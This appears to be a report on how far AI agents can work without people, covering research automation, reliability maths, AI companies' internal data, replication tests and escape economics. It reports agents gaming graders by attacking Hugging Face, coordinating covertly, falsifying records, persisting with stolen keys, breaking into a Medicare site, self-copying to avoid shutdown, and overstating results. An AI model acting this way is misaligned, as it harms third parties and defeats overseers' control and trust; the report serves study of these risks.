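### Open-ended research

Research on AI matters especially here because AI systems that could do all of it could build their own, more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that although agents now make progress on research tasks with easily checked answers, such tasks cover only a narrow part of research.

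In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can write and run all the code for a study without producing research that experts accept.

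In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set two models a harder task with a numerical score. They had to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of that method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they can invent one.

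The difficulty of marking open-ended work can't fully explain these low scores, because a computer can measure the gain from a training method. The models also had to think of something worth trying, and each experiment took time and money. A coding agent can run a test repeatedly and get an answer in seconds, which is possible in few research projects.

### From long tasks to permanent operation

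An AI system could work indefinitely without having an unlimited time horizon. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Cotra suspects that most very long projects can partly be split up in the same way. A team can easily divide a project that would take one person a month, but cannot usefully divide an hour of debugging. So once AI agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might keep a project of any size going by dividing it among AI workers. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

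Much ordinary work already comes in small pieces. The wholesaler's agent places one order after another, and no order takes long. Whether it can run for years without help depends on how often it makes a fatal error, meaning one that stops it until a person steps in, such as locking itself out of the company's bank account.

If a system's chance of getting through a day without a fatal error is always p, its chance of getting through n days is p^n. At 99% a day, its chance of lasting a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a year, it needs about 99.97% a day, which means one fatal error every nine and a half years on average.

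| Chance of a day without a fatal error | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of lasting a year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 2.6% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 97% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 99.97% | 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.997% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A one-month trial would hardly distinguish the bottom three rows, although their results differ greatly over ten years. The calculations also use the same risk for every day. In practice, the risk may fall as engineers fix faults, or rise if a supplier redesigns its website and confuses an agent that has worked well for months.

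Readers can't work out these daily figures from METR's chart, which measures whether models complete tasks. A model that fails half of its week-long tasks produces a lot of bad work, but it may still be running after the week ends.

### Recovering from errors

A system that can recover from its own mistakes can make far more of them and still keep working. Suppose it makes a serious error on 1% of days and recovers without help from a share r of these errors. Its daily chance of a fatal error is then 0.01 × (1 − r). Its chance of lasting a year is 2.6% if it never recovers, 16% if it recovers half the time, 69% if it recovers 90% of the time, and about 90% if it recovers 97% of the time. Raising recovery from zero to 97% therefore improves its chances as much as cutting the number of serious errors more than thirtyfold.

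The simplest way for an AI system to recover from a failure is to try again. This helps with tasks at which the system sometimes succeeds, but not with the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

A system also has to notice when something has gone wrong. In one of Epoch's October trials, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias might approve its own mistakes when it checks its work.

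A second copy of the system could take over when the first fails. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any day, and the surviving copy always repairs the other overnight. If the failures are independent, both copies fail together on 0.01% of days, and the pair has a 96% chance of lasting a year. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a tenth of each copy's failures hit both at once, the pair's chance of lasting a year falls to about 67%. Using different models would help, as long as they don't share weaknesses.

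People currently do much of this recovery, such as restarting the program, resetting the password or paying the overdue bill. With their help, a service can run for ten years on an agent that would not have lasted a month alone, so its record shows how well the agent and the engineers work together.

### What people supply in these tests

Nearly all of these tests measure how well an AI works alone on a task it is given. People choose the goal, write the instructions and provide the computers, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could find its own computing power or keep a power station running. METR's time horizons come mainly from tests in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR also found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks.

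Each attempt at a METR task also starts afresh, so an agent that wastes its budget on one task has a full budget for the next. But when an AI runs a shop for months, a bad purchase in March leaves less money in April.

METR's staff also keep the tests running. The thousand or so runs needed to evaluate a model should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks. This is partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or the tasks need fixing, and staff have to restart the runs.

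## How much human work remains inside AI companies

AI companies are probably automating their own work faster than anyone else. They can run unreleased models on far more computing power than most customers can afford, and their staff know how agents tend to fail. If agents still need a lot of help there, other employers have little reason to expect them to do similarly difficult work alone. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got their first detailed figures from inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though each set measures something different.

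### What people do in AI research

Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI building its successors without any people. Writing code is only part of that work. People at an AI company also choose which questions to study, design the experiments, judge what the results mean and divide limited computing power among projects. A company could automate nearly all its programming and still depend on people for these four jobs.

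OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) sorts agents' work into six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. In January agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, including much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

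That last figure is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Someone can cancel a project in one sentence, but the code for it may run to thousands of lines. Planning would take up few tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI gives more useful evidence when it states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

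### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until June, OpenAI's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. In August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents' share of the hours, about three quarters, may differ from their share of the research, because an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as many hours as one that solves the problem.

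Agents have taken over some of the work of helping OpenAI researchers with broken experiments, and the people who did it have moved to other work. Several teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help.

OpenAI has also measured how often agents finish what researchers ask of them. It published the results on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same title. The subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to agents being much better at some tasks than at others of similar difficulty. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person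 two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users.

Despite these fast improvements, people are still involved in most of the longer tasks. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern, as OpenAI defines it, works under human direction, so this is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks. Between January and July, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

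These figures depend on researchers' habits as well as agents' abilities. A researcher in a hurry may correct an agent that would have found its own mistake an hour later. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, which keeps the success rate down. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. Open-ended research probably produces more unclear outcomes than debugging does, so the published rates may overstate how often agents succeed at the work that would be hardest to take over from people.

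### Code changes at Google DeepMind

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. The company published the 88% figure in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the news site Decrypt reported it in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

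The 88% figure measures how often people are involved, but not how much they do. An engineer who types one line of instructions counts as contributing, as does one who rewrites half the file. If engineers' contributions shrank from an hour to a minute per change, Google DeepMind would need far less human labour, but the figure would still be 88%. It would fall only when agents started making changes that nobody had asked for or corrected, so it is a reasonable measure of their independence.

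### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, look at its records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review for eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

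METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

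Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to learn which human jobs Anthropic's research still depends on. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of that analysis in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also cautioned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

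The redactions matter more because Anthropic has tied its safety rules to this number. Its policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed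 the early warning threshold.

An index of benchmark scores is a poor way to find out whether people are still needed. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast while people still made every important decision, just as a factory can double its output by buying better tools. If one trusts METR's judgement about the evidence it could not publish, its result is strong evidence that AI has become very useful in AI research, but it provides little evidence on whether Anthropic could do without its researchers.

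### How much faster the researchers must be

METR's estimate can still support a rough guess about labour. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, makes one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI affects only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if methods used to contribute two thirds of progress and computing power grows as before, the contribution from methods has to rise to five thirds, or 2.5 times what it was. If methods and computing power contributed equally, it has to triple. Cotra allows for some doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up and uses a range of two to three times.

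Cotra then notes that finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With no extra computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. She estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

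The agreement offers limited reassurance. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were framed poorly for that purpose, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take nearly forty times.

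If the tenfold figure is about right, Anthropic's researchers can still be doing at most about a tenth of the old work. If a project that used to take a researcher 100 hours now takes 10, the researcher can be doing at most 10 hours of the original work, even if AI does the other 90 instantly. A twentyfold speed-up would likewise leave people at most 5% of the work. But as long as a person has to do that 5%, the speed-up can't exceed twentyfold, however fast AI does the rest.

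OpenAI similarly wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. In that comparison, researchers are extremely productive but still completely necessary, so large speed-ups are not evidence that research will soon stop needing people.

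### Why benchmarks and company records disagree

About two weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, a comparison by Naam seemed to support the opposite conclusion. He converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon of the kind METR measures, then compared it with the length of task that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon predicted from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

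Those numbers are consistent with agents completing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, even though they seem far too low. If OpenAI's October success rates follow the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with three hours and six hours as rough midpoints of the two bands, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is less than twenty minutes. Success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, so agents reach 80% only on very short ones. This calculation extrapolates far from only two data points, and the 80% figure is much less certain than the 50% one.

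One of the three objections Naam considers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. This could distort the ratios, but using METR's own results instead would not close the gap. If the latest models have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, that is still nearly twenty times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead. That could explain part of the gap on 1 September, where he compared both companies with a single estimate for the leading model. But it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because for those he compared each company's internal results with its own models. Anthropic has not released comparable data on its agents, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

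The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, deserves the most weight. METR leaves out nearly every task that people cannot do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. The table below shows how excluding impossible requests changes OpenAI's implied 80% horizon.

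| Share of requests that nobody could complete | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One in ten | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| One in five | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

Impossible requests on this scale would shrink Naam's gap from 33 times to about 12 times, so they could not explain all of it. They would have a much larger effect on his claim that the gap is widening because agents improve slowly at real work. The 80% horizon grew by about a quarter in seven months if no requests were impossible, but more than doubled if a fifth were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of requests were impossible.

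METR also times people who are new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates concern work its researchers know well. If a newcomer needed four hours for a task an insider could do in one, it would count as four times longer on METR's scale. Combined with a fifth of requests being impossible, this would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR's agents also receive complete written instructions, whereas a researcher's request may rely on an earlier conversation that the agent never saw.

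The two measures are not directly comparable, so the ratios do not show that METR's chart is wrong about what it measures. But Naam is right that a horizon of a working week does not mean an AI company can leave its agents alone for a week. The internal figures are much better evidence of how much human help agents need today. METR's tasks remain the better guide to whether the models themselves are improving, because the tasks do not get harder as researchers become more ambitious.

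### Who controls the computing power

OpenAI's records also contain a rare natural experiment on the last of the four human jobs, dividing up computing power. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%.

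People could still stop a particular line of research, but doing so did not stop research in general, because staff moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Those models' share rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut. OpenAI concluded that anyone discussing how to slow AI down has to consider where the freed computing power will go.

Some leaders of AI companies want a general slowdown. When OpenAI released its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal on 12 September, during METR's visit (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

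OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The remaining human work at AI companies therefore includes checking research agents, which may be getting harder as the agents improve. If the companies automate the research first, the people who stay will mostly be supervisors, and they will depend on being able to switch off the computers that the agents use.

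## Whether AI can keep itself running outside its operators' computers

An AI system that kept running elsewhere after its operators switched off their computers would have independence in computing. Most research on this concerns autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help.

### What an escaped AI would need

An AI system that left its operator's computers would need a copy of its model. The model is mainly a very large file of trained numbers, called weights, which many AI companies guard closely. The system would also need computers powerful enough to run the model, and money to rent them unless it used them without permission. It would then have to keep running while its former operator, the owners of the computers and perhaps the police tried to stop it.

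The building-materials wholesaler's agent has none of these. Its model runs on the AI company's computers, and the agent's program sends each question there and waits for the answer. If the agent copied that program onto a thousand machines, every copy would stop working when the AI company closed the wholesaler's account.

### Replication tests in 2025

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, tests the four requirements separately. It has 20 families of tasks, which contain 86 individual tasks by one of the institute's counts and 65 by another. It uses simulated websites and people instead of real ones where possible. The institute tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

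The models did well at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable computer from a cloud company or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, which imitated the checks financial firms run on new customers. Models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when the institute used the hardest versions of the tasks.

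Those scores measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. In a real escape, the first failure might alert the company's security staff. The model would also have to complete every step in sequence. If an escape took 20 steps and the model managed each one 90% of the time, it would complete them all only about 12% of the time.

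So the institute concludes that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate, but that one that can do them all might still fail in practice. Some scores may also understate what the models could do, because models sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not started, refused to continue once they identified the task as a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. The results describe the models of early 2025. The institute expected much better results on the identity check soon, because image generators had improved since it ran the test.

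*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves to another machine when told to do so but not how. Each system had ten tries, and a try counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end and answered messages. Eleven systems succeeded. Success rates rose from 10% for a model small enough to run on a personal computer to 70% for one nearly nine times larger. In some further trials, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

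This test left out most of what would make a real escape difficult. The researchers gave each system access to a target machine, and both ran in isolated compartments on a physical server in the laboratory. The copies did not have to pay for server space, and nobody tried to track them down afterwards. Most of the models had weights that their developers publish, so those models could be copied without stealing the weights.

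Pan and colleagues had a good reason to choose models with public weights. If an agent depends on a model running on a company's servers, so do its copies, and they all stop when the company turns those servers off. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models, whose weights they keep private, and judged the risk of replication to be minimal. The Fudan result is largely compatible with that judgement, although the researchers present it as a challenge, because copying a model is much easier when its weights are already available. For a model with public weights, the main obstacles are getting money and staying in operation.

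Researchers have since gone further with the prototype virus that Jack Clark described, which breaks into machines and runs AI models on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began in a test in early July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

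The agents seem to have been trying to get a pass mark. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents given these looked for ways to fool the marking software. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the software to also read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answers in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the marking worked. OpenAI had not included a check of the work record, so the answers they already had would have passed.

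Several agents acted as managers. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Agents that had little chance of passing their own exercise sometimes ruined it deliberately to get information for the group. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board quickly joined in. They thought it would help the others and were generally inclined to help their peers.

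METR learned about these motives from the agents' written reasoning. It relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand very long records, and admits that this was often unreliable. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified small parts of what they did, apparently to test ways of fooling the marking software. Future investigators may learn less from agents' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its Astra model can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

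According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer and relayed some of their traffic through a program that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal. They also ran commands inside Hugging Face's live systems. Those outside computers carried out instructions and sent back results, but the models that chose the instructions kept running on OpenAI's research computers.

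The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why they ended. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI then stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 29 July it had shut down the family of models mainly responsible and restricted access to their weights.

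### What the agents left behind

OpenAI had already shut down one message board by then. Agents in training had started leaving notes for one another in May, when one asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised internal server offline and cancelled the agents' access. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had set up a new board. Fortune also reported that OpenAI agents had used an outside German wiki as a message board earlier in the year.

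On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Each agent's notes and stolen keys remained after its run ended, so later agents could continue its work. A group of agents could last a long time in this way, even if each one ran only briefly. Someone would still have to keep starting new agents, as OpenAI did in July.

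These events are weak evidence that agents can withstand a determined attempt to stop them, because for a long time nobody made one. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down nearly all of the models' work in about three days.

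OpenAI's slow response is still worrying. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thought it might be the last one people get.

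### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get unpublished data from one public body, then tried a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got into the server behind the site and retrieved both public and unpublished data.

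An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website during internal training and evaluation (OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026)). It seems to have done so only to get the figures it had been asked to find. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the breach to climbing a fence that was not particularly high, which nobody had asked the agent to do. He said the information was not very sensitive and had since been made public (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)).

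Nobody stepped in to stop the agent. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had looked at patients' records or kept access to the server. The government closed the site and moved the data to more secure systems.

### Whether any agent outlived its operator's support

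No agent kept itself running outside its operators' computers in either incident. OpenAI provided the models, computers and electricity throughout, and the agents used other people's machines only for particular jobs.

| | Money | Outside computers | A copy of the model | Staying in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Models raised some from simulated people but failed the identity check | Models could rent them | Models struggled against realistic defences | Models struggled |
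| Fudan University, 2025 | Not needed | The researchers supplied them | The researchers supplied it | Nobody hunted for the copies |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI paid | Agents used them without permission | The models stayed with OpenAI | Agents regained access once, until OpenAI shut the models down |
| Medicare, June 2026 | OpenAI paid | The agent broke into a server | The model stayed with OpenAI | No sign that the agent kept its access |

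The incidents show that agents can now get into well-run organisations' computers without permission, which would probably have been much harder for the models of early 2025. They don't show whether an agent could take its own weights and run them elsewhere, because the aims investigators found concerned marks and medical statistics, not survival. An agent that aimed to survive might behave very differently.

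No escape has been well documented, but that would be more reassuring if companies noticed break-ins quickly. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the one in Australia, even though that agent had made no serious attempt to hide from people.

### What an escaped copy would have to earn

An escaped copy that rents its computers has to earn enough to cover the rent. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a suitable chip that costs $1 an hour, which the AI would have to keep earning without help. If it can earn more than that, it can pay for additional copies, which earn money in turn, and the number of copies grows exponentially until something limits it.

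A leading model would need many chips. Suppose its weights take up 5 terabytes, each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and each chip costs a dollar an hour, a round number for illustration. The weights alone would need 63 chips, so a working copy might use 64 and cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. A small model that fits on one chip would cost less than $9,000 a year. One set of chips can also run many agents at once. If 100 agents share the large model, each has to earn only 64 cents an hour, but the group has to find enough paid work for all 100.

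Copies multiply only if they can pay for new ones before someone shuts them down. Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour and its computing costs c dollars an hour. Setting up another copy costs K dollars, and a copy runs for an average of T hours before someone stops it. The number of copies grows if

T × (r − c) > K

The table below uses the large model's cost of $64 an hour and assumes that a new copy costs $10,000 to set up.

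| Earnings per hour | Surplus per hour | Time needed to pay for another copy |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | None (a loss of $4) | The copy runs out of money |
| $70 | $6 | 69 days |
| $100 | $36 | 12 days |
| $200 | $136 | 3 days |

If investigators shut copies down after 30 days on average, copies earning $70 an hour die out, because each pays for fewer than one successor. Copies earning $100 an hour pay for between two and three successors each, so their number grows. Investigators could reverse this growth without finding every copy by cutting their average life to less than 12 days.

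Honest work might not produce a surplus for long, because legal AI services would compete for the same customers and could rent computers openly and in bulk. If competition pushes the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the AI, as the critic of gradual disempowerment suggested it might, a copy that also has to pay to stay hidden will lose money on every job.

The remaining option would be crime. A copy could steal money to increase its income, and using computers without permission would cut its costs to almost nothing. A system that was good enough at breaking into computers could keep running without earning anything. Its main problem would be getting noticed by the computers' owners. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Copies that lasted only two days in each place would constantly have to find new computers.

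### Whether escaped AI would matter

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that an AI able to cover its own costs, adapt and hide could not be recalled, because by then people would have shared its weights widely and anyone could start it again. Copies could also lie dormant on ordinary computers, and a single surviving copy would be enough for the AI to spread again. Shutting down the internet would not be a solution, because cities depend on it for food deliveries.

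The author does not expect the first such systems to kill everyone, and thinks early versions might be stupid enough for people to stop. The author worries that, over time, attempts to remove the copies would leave behind those best at hiding and resisting shutdown, so later copies would increasingly have those traits. The author estimates a 60% chance that AI that can fully adapt will cause a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

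Others think this threat is overrated, because escaped copies would be poor and would have to work at the edges of society while companies and police looked for them. Growth would make them easier to find. Copies that spent millions of dollars on computing would resemble a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to pursue.

Escaped models would also soon be out of date. If the length of the tasks that leading models can do keeps growing tenfold a year, then a year after a model escaped, the leading models could do tasks ten times as long, and defenders would be using them to look for it. To keep up, the escaped model would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve theirs, with far less computing power. Meanwhile, companies would be running millions of copies of better models, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. If those models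 had bad aims, they could do much more damage from inside the companies than a few escaped models could.

This last argument is strong while the laboratories keep advancing, but a general slowdown would weaken it. Escaped copies would not obey a pause, and they might use the time to catch up. They might also steal the laboratories' newer models instead of developing their own. Sceptics answer that governments able to enforce a pause could also restrict escaped copies' access to computing power.

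They are probably right that governments could keep such copies few and poor, but removing every copy would be much harder. A pause mainly requires controlling a few companies with enormous data centres, whereas running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and suitable chips are scattered around the world. Dozens of countries would have to cooperate in the search, and they might not bother if the copies did freelance work, paid for their servers and caused no obvious harm.

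Escaped AI could therefore be very hard to eliminate and still do little damage for years. It would become much more dangerous if it could improve itself substantially with modest computing power, because it would no longer fall behind, or if nobody looked for escaped copies for a long time, because even a small surplus would then add up.

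## Power, transport and factories run with few operators

AI agents have worked alone on long tasks for only a year or two, but trains, power grids and factories have run with few people for decades. Their record shows which human jobs disappear when machines take over and which stay. Much of the older machinery follows fixed rules and involves no AI, but it is still good evidence about upkeep, because a train with a broken door needs a mechanic whatever software drives it.

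### Driverless metros

The first fully automated metro line opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the international association of public transport. Automated lines made up 2,279 of the world's 20,453 kilometres of metro, or 11%.

These trains need no driver or attendant on board. Control room staff still watch the line, talk to passengers over an intercom and decide what to do about smoke in a tunnel. Technicians maintain the trains, track and signals, and station staff can usually reach a stopped train and drive it manually.

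Engineers could remove the driver so early because metro lines already kept out most of the hazards a driver has to watch for. Metro trains run on their own track, with no cyclists or crossings, and many automated lines have platform doors that keep people off the rails. The control system monitors the position of every train, so it mainly has to keep trains apart, stop them in the right place and work the doors.

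Automating an old line is slow and expensive. Paris spent about five years converting Line 1, which opened in 1900, while keeping it in service. Automating a line from the start is much easier. Between 2020 and 2023 the automated network grew by 75%, or nearly 1,000 kilometres, while metros as a whole grew by about 3,100 kilometres. Even allowing for some conversions, more than a quarter of new metro track was probably driverless.

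Metro companies that have automated driving are now looking for savings in supervision and repair. In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, RATP Dev, which runs metros in several countries, recommends robotics, AI-supported supervision, and maintenance based on the measured condition of equipment. It also warns that connecting more equipment gives hackers more ways in.

### Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

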